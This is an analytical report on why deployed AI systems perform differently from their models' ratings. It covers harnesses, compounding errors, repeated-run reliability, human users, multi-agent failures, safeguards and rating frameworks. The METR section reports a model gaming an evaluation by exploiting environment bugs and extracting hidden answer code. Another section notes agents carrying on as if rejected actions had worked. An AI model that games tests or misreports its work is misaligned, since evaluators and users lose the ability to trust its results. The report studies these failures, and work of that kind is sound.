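The advantage of a particular harness does seem to fade. Poetiq's 54% on ARC-AGI-2 was a record for a verified system of its kind in 2025. By July 2026, Opus 5 had scored 90.4% at maximum effort in ARC Prize's regular test of the model. ARC Prize expects the best ideas from harnesses to become part of the models themselves, as happened with chain-of-thought prompting. Users asked models to reason step by step before developers began training models to do so. A harness that stores and organises notes may likewise become unnecessary on today's puzzles but still help a great deal on longer tasks that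 models cannot yet manage alone.

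## When does a deployed system do worse than its model's rating suggests?

A better harness can raise a model's score by dozens of points, but a deployed system can also do much worse than its model's rating suggests. Errors may build up over a long job, people may not use the model's full abilities, or work may go wrong when one AI agent hands it to another. Companies also withhold some capabilities.

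### Errors over many steps

A coding assistant that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete only about 36% of jobs with 20 steps if its errors are independent (0.95²⁰). A harness that tests each step and repairs four errors in five would cut the error rate per step from 5% to 1%. The assistant would then complete about 82% of the jobs (0.99²⁰).

These numbers are illustrative and assume that the checks never spoil a correct step. If the checks spoiled one correct step in a hundred, the assistant would complete only about 67%.

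Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general formula. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of completing the whole job falls to *s* after this many steps:

ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

For a 50% chance of completing the whole job (*s*), the job can be about 14 steps long when accuracy per step (*p*) is 95%, and about 69 steps when *p* is 99%. Raising *p* by four percentage points therefore makes the feasible job about five times as long.

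The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, that errors are independent, and that any error ruins the job. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long reasoning tasks, found that errors concentrate on a few hard steps. If 18 of 20 steps always succeed and the other two each succeed half the time, the average success rate per step is 95%, but the whole job succeeds only 25% of the time. Dependence between errors can instead raise the job's success rate. If an assistant gets every step right in 95% of jobs and every step wrong in the rest, it also averages 95% per step, but it completes 95% of its jobs.

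An early error can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task in which models received a list of words with a number for each, then were given one word per turn and asked to add its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without reasoning first, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it was more likely than not to have made a mistake. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted into the conversation history, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not.

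Deleting the earlier turns also reduced the problem for models that did not reason first. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, models did better when the harness kept their earlier reasoning. A harness helps by keeping correct conclusions, but it may do harm if some of the conclusions it keeps are wrong.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) shows how a harness can repair errors in a long chain of steps. A model had to calculate an MD5 checksum, a short code derived from a piece of data, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. At 99% accuracy per step, only 14% of such chains would end correctly. The researchers made the arithmetic reliable by repeating each basic operation and comparing the answers. In a different task, Sinha and colleagues took majority votes on a model's output for a whole turn and gained little. In both tasks, voting can only remove errors that vary from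 one attempt to the next, not mistakes the model makes every time.

Researchers have also used METR's data to try to infer how errors accumulate. The data measure a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent's risk of failure is the same for each minute of that time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would then have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. Later analyses found that the risk seemed to decline as a task went on, and Ord abandoned the assumption of constant risk.

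*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the usual graph of success against task length cannot establish whether an agent's risk of failure declines during a task. In a hypothetical example, an agent's risk is constant within every task. Its chance of success halves with every 10 minutes of task length on half of its tasks, and with every 100 minutes on the other half. Its overall success rate falls to 50% at about 26 minutes but does not reach 25% until about 100 minutes. The risk appears to decline only because the successes on longer tasks come mostly from the easier half.

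Repeated runs of the same task are better evidence. Zhao's analysis of such runs is evidence against a constant or falling risk of failure for five leading models in METR's older dataset, but it rests on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. In the newer dataset, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Ord's figure of 25% for two days' work is therefore a rough guide at best.

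### The same task twenty times

A single score does not show whether an agent would succeed again on the same task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many studies report only the success rate for a first attempt, often from a single run.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, had models attempt 507 business tasks 20 times each. The tasks included changing hotel bookings, processing refunds and updating insurance claims. All the models had the same instructions and tools. Software checked the company's records after each attempt, so an agent failed if it changed the wrong record or made an extra change, even if its final message sounded convincing. The results for four of the models were:

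| Model | Average success per attempt | Tasks completed in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 46.89% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% |

If Opus 5 had had the same 66.5% chance on every attempt at every task, it would have completed about 3 tasks in 10,000 all 20 times. It completed almost half of them all 20 times, so its failures were concentrated on particular tasks. Agents in METR's data show a similar pattern. In an analysis that Zhao cites, repeated runs of a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. Some of this agreement may be artificial, because runs launched together can share a technical fault.

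Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but Astra succeeded on every attempt at far more tasks. On each model's remaining tasks, Astra succeeded in about 22% of attempts and Kimi-K3 in about 48%. A business could safely give Astra the tasks it always completes, if the business knew which ones they were. Kimi-K3's work would need checking much more often.

A high score on another benchmark did not guarantee a high score on these business tasks. Astra had almost perfect results on ARC-AGI-3 in its best harness, but it succeeded in a smaller share of its attempts at the business tasks than OpenAI's older GPT-5.4, which averaged 65.36%. Results also varied greatly by type of business. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% of its attempts at retail tasks and 8% of its attempts at car insurance tasks.

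Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested whether newer models are more reliable. They ran 15 models released in the 24 months to mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks, repeating each task five times per model. They also reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. Accuracy rose considerably over the period, but the overall reliability score rose only slightly, with a moderate gain in customer service and almost none on the general tasks.

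One part of that score measures whether repeated attempts have the same outcome. For each task, it is

(2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. Five successes out of five give a score of 1, and three out of five give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The measure is therefore useful only alongside accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues found that most models coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. They also asked the agents after each task how confident they were. On the general tasks, newer models were not noticeably better than older ones at reporting higher confidence when they had succeeded than when they had failed, and some were worse. It would therefore be risky to rely on an agent's confidence to identify the tasks it can do dependably.

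Li and colleagues attribute 97% of Astra's failures and 96% of Opus 5's to tool use. This seems to conflict with what Rabanser's group found about tools, but the two studies may be compatible. The faults that Rabanser's group introduced included timeouts, which an agent can often overcome by retrying. The tool-use category in Li's study also includes searches that found nothing and actions that the system rejected because a condition was unmet. Retrying does not help with these, and the agents sometimes carried on as if the action had worked.

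Reliability can also depend on whether the right response is to proceed or to stop. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash was steadier on tasks where it should proceed than on those where it should stop. Claude Sonnet 5 was the opposite.

Each of these figures describes a model together with its harness. Rabanser and colleagues used one harness for each benchmark and acknowledge that other harnesses might give quite different results. A harness that recognised rejected actions and made the agent deal with them might prevent many of the failures that Li's group recorded.

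### People as part of the system

How well a system works also depends on who uses it. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert on their Levels of AGI scale because it made better pictures than most people can draw. But they thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most users found it too difficult to write prompts that got its best results. As evidence, they cited user studies and online marketplaces where skilled prompt writers sold their prompts. Skilled and unskilled users had the same model, so the lower rating applies to the model and an ordinary user together.

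Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford measured a much larger gap in medicine. Their study, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), had 1,298 participants and used ten medical scenarios. Participants had to identify conditions that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or treating the problem at home. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source.

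When given the scenarios directly, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the control group. The gap was smaller for choosing what to do. The models alone made the right choice in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%.

Some participants left out important details when describing the symptoms. In other conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition but the participant did not include it in the final answer. The models date from 2024, so the gap may be different today. But a model with more medical knowledge would not necessarily close it, since the models tested already identified conditions on their own in nearly 95% of cases. A system that asked better questions and presented its conclusions more clearly might help more.

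Bean and colleagues also found that tests with simulated patients did not predict how real people would fail. The same could be true of Li and colleagues' business tasks, in which a language model plays the customer. This customer is cooperative, never changes its goal and provides missing facts when the agent asks. An agent might do worse with real customers who misunderstand a question or leave out something important.

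People can also make a system more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants have become popular despite their errors, partly because developers review the output before using it. In their view, a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures can be good enough when someone checks the work, but not when the agent works alone. A company that removes the reviewer could therefore make its system much less dependable without changing the software.

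### Links between agents

Some systems divide a job among several AI agents. In software development, one agent might plan a program, another write it and a third test it. The links between agents can fail even if each agent does its own part well. A failure of this kind, between two ground programs, led to the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven software frameworks for teams of LLM agents and observed that teams often perform little better than single agents on popular benchmarks. They examined traces, the logs of what the agents wrote and did, and sorted the problems into 14 kinds of failure in three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes the following shares from an early version of the study, based on more than 200 traces. The examples are from the same classification.

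| Category | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 41.77% | An agent ignores explicit instructions for its task |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.94% | An agent disregards what another agent told it |
| Verification | 21.30% | An agent approves a wrong result |

These are shares of the failures, so they do not measure how often the teams failed. More than a third of the failures arose between agents, where testing each agent alone could easily miss them. But the largest category concerns the tasks and roles given to the agents, so better communication between them would not prevent every failure. The published version of the study has more than 1,600 annotated traces, and the shares may differ there.

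*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), which discusses the same classification, points out that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. It concludes that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system.

Several newer papers apply Cemri and colleagues' categories to other systems without repeating the original study. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used them to compare successful and failed runs of agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash as the model, wrong verification occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Some of that difference is expected, since a successful run contains fewer wrong results to approve, but the difference also suggests that better checks could prevent some failures.

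*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two failures in teams of forecasting agents. In one, the agents criticised each other's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. In the other, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. An agent in such a chain could reason sensibly from what it received and still pass on a bad answer.

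Other link failures are much simpler, such as a reply in the wrong format. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, which starts by asking a language model to list a set number of agents in a fixed format. With a Qwen model of 14 billion parameters, formatting errors accounted for 53% of the system's failures on one general benchmark and 57% on a mathematics benchmark. In these cases, AgentVerse never produced a final answer, even if the model could have solved the problem. The researchers chose this example because its results were unusually poor, so it should not be taken as typical. A more capable model, or a harness that accepts imperfect formatting, would probably avoid many of these failures.

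Agent teams also fail in different ways when the agents work for different people and keep their information private. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares such teams with the teams that Cemri and colleagues studied. Some of the earlier problems, such as losing a shared conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own records. Others become worse, and some new problems occur only because the agents serve different people. A test of agents that share all their information may therefore miss problems that would appear if two companies' agents negotiated a contract.

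### Capabilities held back on purpose

A company may also restrict a deployed system to less than its model can do. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement from September 2026, gives results for Astra on two cybersecurity benchmarks, tested without the released product's safeguards. Astra achieved a perfect score on one of them. The released version helps with tasks such as finding and fixing weaknesses in code, but it refuses more advanced security work, so most customers cannot use the full capability that the score represents.

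When a model refuses a task it is able to do, the capability is still in the weights. OpenAI planned to widen access and loosen some safeguards through a separate programme for defenders. If it does, those customers will have a more capable system without any change to the model. Someone who found a way around the safeguards might gain the same capability.

Safeguards can also interfere with harmless work. OpenAI warns that its extra checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including defensive security work. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but for developers using OpenAI's API, the task stops. The same harmless request could therefore succeed in one product and fail in another.

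A system with such limits may still be the better choice for dependable use. OpenAI reports that in its internal safety test for computer tasks, an automatic reviewer reduced the rate of unsafe outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 2.4% to 1.8% for Astra. A score that counts only completed tasks would leave out this benefit, so the safeguard could appear only to lower performance.

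Ordinary product settings can lower performance too. OpenAI reports the highest score Astra achieved at any level of reasoning effort, while a customer may use a lower level to save time or money. OpenAI also ran its tests in a research environment or through its API, and it notes that ChatGPT may give slightly different answers because its instructions and tools differ.

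## Should a rating attach to the model or to the whole system?

A tester who switches off GPT-6 Astra's safeguards and a customer who runs into its refusals can rate its cybersecurity skills differently and both be accurate, because the tester is rating the model and the customer is rating the whole system. Researchers and companies disagree about which of the two should be rated, in large part because they want the rating for different purposes.

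### DeepMind's case for the whole system

In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for rating whole systems. Their paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, proposes testing an AI on ten cognitive faculties, such as perception, memory and reasoning, and reporting the percentage of people it outperforms on each.

They think isolating the model will become increasingly impractical, because developers often keep the inner workings of their systems secret and the parts may be hard to separate. They also expect results for the model alone to become less informative, since a product has its own instructions and tools and may call on other AIs. They add that the human brain also consists of connected modules. Their framework covers what a system can accomplish and leaves open how it does so.

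Burnell and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of rating the whole system. The intelligence credited to a model would depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. A question about a historical event is meant to test memory, but if an AI can search the internet, the question only tests how well it searches. They want researchers to decide separately for each test whether to allow tools.

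Their advice to include "any built-in tools or modules" is also difficult to apply. A browser a company bundles with its assistant presumably counts as built in, but it is less clear whether a browser the customer installs or a program the AI writes for itself during the test would count. Without a rule on this, a developer could raise a system's rating by bundling more tools with it. The rating would also need a date and a version number, because the bundle can change at any time.

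### Abilities and workarounds

Hendrycks and colleagues worry that outside aids hide missing abilities. In their view, a search tool hides that the model cannot reliably recall what it learned in training and has no lasting record of its own experience. They also argue that very long prompts are no substitute for memory on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Anyone who mistakes these workarounds for real abilities may misjudge when AGI will arrive.

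Developers have good reason to run some tests without aids. If an assistant does badly on long projects, they need to know whether the cause is poor memory, poor planning or something else, and a single score for the whole system does not show which.

This is a weaker reason to deny a system credit for what it can do with its aids. Burnell and colleagues consider "long-term" and "short-term" memory to be mechanisms of the human brain that may not apply to AI, so they would measure only how well a system keeps track of information over time. If an assistant saved notes and could still recall every decision correctly a month into a project, they would credit it with memory, while Hendrycks and colleagues would probably suspect a workaround. But if such aids break down over weeks, a month-long test of the whole system should reveal the problem, so there is no need to ban the notes. If the assistant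 passes, it is hard to say what it lacks other than a resemblance to human memory.

Aguilera Briones points out a related gap in the definition used by Hendrycks and colleagues. It does not specify whether an AI qualifies if it performs well only when someone prompts it.

### One harness for everyone, or each maker's own

ARC Prize wants its benchmark to measure the AI, not the ingenuity of the people who built a harness for it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper on the benchmark, explains how preparation can inflate a score. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves. A team can also prepare for this style of game in general by putting suitable strategies into the harness or training a model on similar artificial games. The score may then rise without the AI getting better at anything else.

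When the benchmark launched, ARC Prize therefore announced that it would use no harness for official scores. In practice, it used a minimal one that gave every model the same few sentences of instructions, telling it to win and explaining that its reply would carry over to the next turn.

Treating all models identically can still put some at a disadvantage. This may have happened to Sol, whose reasoning the official harness deleted. OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings used in its own products, because these best match real use in ChatGPT and Codex. It also reports that it had already traced at least one other surprisingly low public score to a generic harness that dropped reasoning.

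OpenAI's proposal has a weakness, since every company would like its models tested under the conditions that suit them best. If each developer chose its own settings, a gap between two models' scores might come from how the developers manage long conversations. Someone who uses an OpenAI model through another company's product also may not get OpenAI's settings.

ARC Prize has since accepted part of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general-purpose settings available to every customer. He conceded "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but he considers it acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. When ARC Prize tested Astra in September 2026, it published results from both the Standard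 harness and the Provider Adapter, and it plans to keep reporting both. It still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

Publishing both results is better than choosing one, because readers can then compare models under common conditions and also see what each can do with its maker's features. Each result has to stay labeled as one or the other, though, or people will repeat the mistaken comparison between Astra and Sol.

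Other test conditions also affect comparisons. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. The policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, yet all the published Astra runs cost more than $17,000. Either the cap has exceptions or the policy does not match practice. A strict cap could cut off a slow model that would have finished more games.

### The most a model could do

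Safety evaluators often care less about a model's typical performance than about the most it could do. A company can replace a harness quickly, but the weights may remain in use for years. If someone steals or publishes them, other people can build any harness around them. Elicitation for a safety test therefore includes removing safeguards where possible. Evaluators who put too little effort into elicitation could declare a dangerous model safe, which is usually worse than overrating a harmless one.

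OpenAI assigns its risk levels to models. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three members of the GPT-5.6 family as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. OpenAI then fits the safeguards to each model's abilities. This order makes sense because a test with the safeguards switched on cannot show how strong they need to be.

An outside evaluator needs a lot of cooperation to test a model this thoroughly. For METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one with fewer restrictions), the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up the Codex harness. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) had already provided some evidence that METR's own simpler harnesses were not limiting models' performance.

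The main objection to this approach is that no set of tests can establish the most a model can do. A model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or tool, and if it passes nearly everything, the tests are too easy to find its limit. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, reports that the second problem has become common. Models such as Claude Opus 4.6 could reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks in METR's suite. METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of 12 hours, meaning it should succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 60 hours.

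The estimate for Sol depended on how METR handled its cheating. The model had exploited bugs in the test environment and, in one task, extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

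METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated in its simple ReAct harness, and METR believes that a harness's prompts can influence how often a model cheats. So an attempt to find a model's limits can still produce a number that depends on the harness. METR concluded that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's post before publication, though METR reports that it did not change its conclusions as a result.

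### How EU law divides them

The EU AI Act of 2024 treats models and systems separately. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. According to the Act's preamble, a model is an essential component of an AI system but becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface.

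The EU AI Act attaches different duties to models and to systems. If a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", its provider must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Whether a system counts as "high-risk" depends mainly on its purpose. A company that uses someone else's model to build software for screening job applicants may therefore have duties that the model's provider does not.

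The rules for models nevertheless cover much of what surrounds them. The criteria EU officials use to decide whether a model poses systemic risk include its autonomy and the tools it can access. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks providers of such models for state-of-the-art elicitation, which can involve changing the harness, tools and computing power used in a test. Under the code, providers should at least match what malicious users could plausibly achieve, and should also match the conditions in which they expect people to use the model, for example with an equivalent harness. A provider could not meet these standards by testing only the bare model, even though the legal duty attaches to the model.

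### Where the model ends

Burnell and colleagues are right that outsiders often cannot isolate a model. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a commercial model may use its own tools behind its API (the interface through which other software sends it requests), where ARC Prize cannot see them. Isolating a model is much easier when its weights are public, because a tester can run it without added tools.

The boundary between model and harness also shifts over time, as it did when step-by-step reasoning became part of the models themselves. A test of "the model alone" may therefore include methods that would have counted as part of a harness a few years ago, so scores from different years are less comparable than they look.

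But an evaluator can measure the effect of a harness without isolating the weights by testing the same model in more than one harness, as ARC Prize did with Astra. Other testers can do the same with any model that accepts requests from outside. The difficulty of separating the parts is still a strong argument against claiming to have rated bare weights.

### Equal tools for people

AGI ratings compare an AI with people, so the people need fair conditions too. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and giving them the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI. If the AI may search the internet during a history test, the people may too, and the test then compares how well each does research.

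Even when people and models have the same tools, their conditions may be unequal, because people bring their own memory. The people in ARC Prize's tests had no scratch pad, but they could remember why they had made their last move. The harness that OpenAI criticised let Sol keep notes, which the people could not do, but it also deleted Sol's reasoning, while the people could still remember theirs.

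The Provider Adapter is arguably closer to the human conditions in this respect. With it, Astra at maximum effort used fewer moves than the median player on 96% of the levels.

Banning tools would not solve the problem either, because Burnell and colleagues count tool use as one of the cognitive abilities they want to measure. For arithmetic, a tester could run the test twice, first with calculators for everyone and then without any.

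### Room for gaming

Developers have more to adjust when the whole system is rated. Chollet's rule excludes harnesses written for ARC-AGI-3, but a company could keep changing a general feature, such as the way it compacts old messages, until its score on the public games improved. If it then offered the feature to all its customers, it would seem to satisfy the rule. A fixed harness prevents this, but the company could still train the model's weights on imitations of the games. The resulting score would come from the model itself but would still be a poor guide to its ability on other tasks.

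Testing on unseen tasks protects a rating more than choosing whether to rate the model or the whole system. Burnell and colleagues want private test sets and an independent party to audit the tasks and results. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rephrasing questions or replacing them with similar ones, which should expose a system that has only learned the originals.

ARC Prize requires model providers to agree not to retain data from its semi-private games. It also checks the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of overfitting, but its documents imply opposite directions for that gap. The benchmark paper describes the public games as materially easier than the private ones, while the testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set. Sol scored higher on the public games, which fits the paper better. Until ARC Prize resolves the contradiction, a gap in either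 direction will be hard to interpret.

### Forecasts, risk assessments and purchases

A forecaster needs measurements that are comparable over time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures AI agents, so each result describes a model in a harness. If harnesses improve along with models, the trend combines both improvements. This suits a forecast of what AI will be able to do, because future users will benefit from both. To find out how much of the progress comes from the models, the forecaster would need a second series of tests in a fixed harness. Tests without aids could also help identify which missing abilities are holding progress back.

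Small harness effects may not show up in such data. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR warns that a time horizon measures how much human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, not how long it can work alone.

A risk assessment should start with the model under strong elicitation and then consider where and how people use it. In November 2025 METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on earlier models. It relied partly on the model's time horizon, which it estimated at 2 hours 42 minutes. It also found no risk-critical changes in the model's design, training incentives, or the actions and resources open to it. The same weights could become more dangerous if a company gave them wider access to its computers.

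For risks from misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims that its developers did not intend, METR now prefers to assess a unit larger than either the model or the product. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes periodic assessments of a whole company as much more promising than assessments of a single model at its public release. A company may use a model internally long before customers see it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining three things that tests of the weights alone could not show: incidents inside the company, whether its internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up its own research.

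A buyer should test the deployed system on the work it will have to do. Burnell and colleagues do not consider their own cognitive tests a substitute for this, and call it "absolutely critical" to evaluate important workflows before deployment. An insurer choosing between two claims assistants could give both the same hundred past claims, using its own staff and the settings it intends to pay for. Published ratings of the underlying models could help it draw up the shortlist. OpenAI's recommended settings are a reasonable guide for an insurer that plans to use ChatGPT or Codex, but one that builds its own assistant through the API must test its own harness. The insurer should also record the version and settings it tested, because the supplier may change them after the sale.

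## Would an integration or system readiness scale work for AI?

Nobody seems to have published an IRL or SRL rating of an AI agent. Researchers have proposed several readiness scales for machine learning, but these mostly adapt the TRL, and those that cover integration treat it as one level on a single scale.

### Readiness scales for machine learning

The closest attempt to apply IRLs to AI was a panel discussion at the 2024 workshop that the National Academies summarised, though the panel did not rate any system. One panellist was Scott Fisher of ECS Technologies, the lead integrator for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse surveillance imagery. His team had not heard of IRLs when it began and worked out its own way to identify the important integration points. He thought the generic IRLs did not help at all with AI and would have preferred levels written for particular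 kinds of AI work. Another panellist, Captain Xavier Lugo, who led a DoD task force on generative AI, found it hard to define "good enough" integration and warned that "an 8 in hardware doesn't mean the same in AI". Both men saw some value in IRLs as a shared vocabulary or a prompt for thinking, but neither wanted them to be required.

*Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (Lavin and Renard, 2020) adapted the TRL to models, data pipelines, software modules and combinations of these, and gave a whole system the lowest level of its parts. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021) developed this idea into a fuller framework and illustrated it with projects from several organisations. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) adapts TRLs to autonomous spacecraft. Its appendix summarises other scales, including ones for algorithms, data, manufacturing and human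 users, but does not list one for integration.

Medical researchers have applied TRLs to AI studies. *Mapping and Summarizing the Research on AI Systems* reviewed work on AI for triage and for taking medical histories, and put 76 of 86 studies at level 5 or below. *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* put 74% of 1,263 studies at level 4 or below. These counts show how little of the research has reached patients. But in the triage review, "model integration" is the ninth and last level, and only two studies reached it. A hospital needs to know much earlier if its records system and the model use different units, and an IRL could rate the connection between them from the start.

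Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, have almost the opposite complaint about TRLs from the Stevens group. They think TRLs depend too much on integration milestones and overlook how the AI itself behaves. For example, a target recogniser could work in a field demonstration and earn TRL 7, then fail on images unlike those it was trained on. They propose five criteria for military AI, and a system must meet a minimum standard on each:

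- alignment with the commanders' goals and rules
- confidence justified by testing
- governance
- data readiness
- human readiness

Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, report case studies in which a framework with these five criteria rated some commercially mature systems (TRL 9) as low as level 1. The two kinds of rating can therefore differ greatly, but the case studies do not establish that systems the framework rates low fail more often.

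Vasquez and colleagues also built their own nine-level scale from three earlier ones. Language models read a description of an AI project. One judges how realistic the tests were and assigns a provisional level, and six others look for stated problems in areas such as data quality or the legal right to use the data. An ordinary program then calculates:

level = min(provisional level, six caps, certification cap)

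Each of the six caps is 9 if the description states no problem, and 6 or 4 if it states one. The certification cap is 7 for an uncertified system in a regulated field and 9 otherwise. An image-analysis model described in one thesis was already running on a public cloud service and got a provisional level of 7, which a cap reduced to 4.

The researchers tried the method on ten graduate theses from one institution. The average level was 4.5, compared with 6.2 when a single language model applied an earlier AI version of the TRL. They consider 6.2 inflated, since student projects are rarely close to deployment, but they had no expert ratings to compare with and do not claim that their method is accurate. A student can also get a higher level by not reporting a flaw. A thesis on detecting tomatoes fell from 5 to 4 because the student reported that its validation data were unbalanced, and it would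 apparently have stayed at 5 otherwise.

### What carries over

Listing and testing links suits AI systems well. A coding assistant has links between the model and its tools, between the harness and its saved notes, and between the assistant and the developer who reviews its changes, and each can be tested separately. To test compaction, an evaluator could let the assistant discover early in a job that a repair breaks something else, wait until the harness has shortened the history, and see whether the model proposes the same repair again. To test a link to a booking system, the evaluator could make the system reject a change and see whether the agent notices, which the agents in Li and colleagues' business tasks sometimes failed to do. These tests are as simple as the known thruster firing that could have exposed the Mars Climate Orbiter's error.

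The IRL definitions would need some work before evaluators could use them this way. The orbiter's file was always in the wrong units, whereas a model might format its commands correctly 97 times in 100. A link must meet its requirements to reach level 7, so someone would have to decide what failure rate is acceptable, which is Lugo's problem of defining "good enough". Jane Pinelis, who chaired the AI panel, and others at the workshop also thought that IRLs left out people and their training. That would be a serious omission for a medical chatbot whose users fail to mention important symptoms.

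AI evaluators could also adopt the practice of naming the exact configuration they rate. SRLs can be compared over time only while the list of parts and links stays fixed, and an agent's score likewise applies to one combination of model, harness and tools. Vasquez and colleagues have a related rule that maturity "is not inherited", so a company that builds a claims assistant on a widely used model can't count the model's record as the assistant's own.

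Kujawski's warning about averages applies to AI too. Suppose an assistant searches well and keeps accurate notes, but its approval step sometimes lets it delete files without permission. The average level of its parts could still be high. Lavin and Renard, like Vasquez's group, would give the system the level of its weakest essential part, and Browne and Bailey's separate criteria would also show the failure. At the workshop, Steven Hirshorn of NASA saw no practical use for an equation that combined readiness levels. Pinelis added that a universal equation could be dangerous, because the right weights differ between missions.

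### Why the formula cannot credit a good harness

The Stevens researchers designed the SRL partly because rating technologies separately could make a system look more ready than it was. People who object to bare-model ratings usually worry about the opposite, that the ratings make AI systems look less capable than they are. The SRL formula cannot correct such an underestimate, because a system's SRL can never exceed the scaled TRL of its best component.

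To see why, let tⱼ be the scaled TRL of technology *j*, let rᵢⱼ be the scaled IRL of its link to technology *i*, and let *T* be the highest scaled TRL in the system. A scaled IRL is at most 1, so for every link

rᵢⱼ × tⱼ ≤ tⱼ ≤ T

The score of technology *i* is the sum of mᵢ such products, including one for itself, divided by mᵢ. Therefore

SRLᵢ ≤ (mᵢ × T) / mᵢ = T

The system's SRL is the average of these scores, so it cannot exceed *T* either. It equals *T* only if every technology is as mature as the best one and every link is at IRL 9.

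The limit holds in Kujawski's example against the index. The technology that scored above its own scaled TRL still scored well below the 1.00 of the most mature technology.

An SRL can be higher than the rating of the model alone. If a model is at TRL 6, its harness is at TRL 9 and the link is perfect, the SRL is 0.83, compared with 0.67 for the model. But the increase comes from averaging in the harness's rating, so it would be the same whether the harness doubled the model's test score or left it unchanged.

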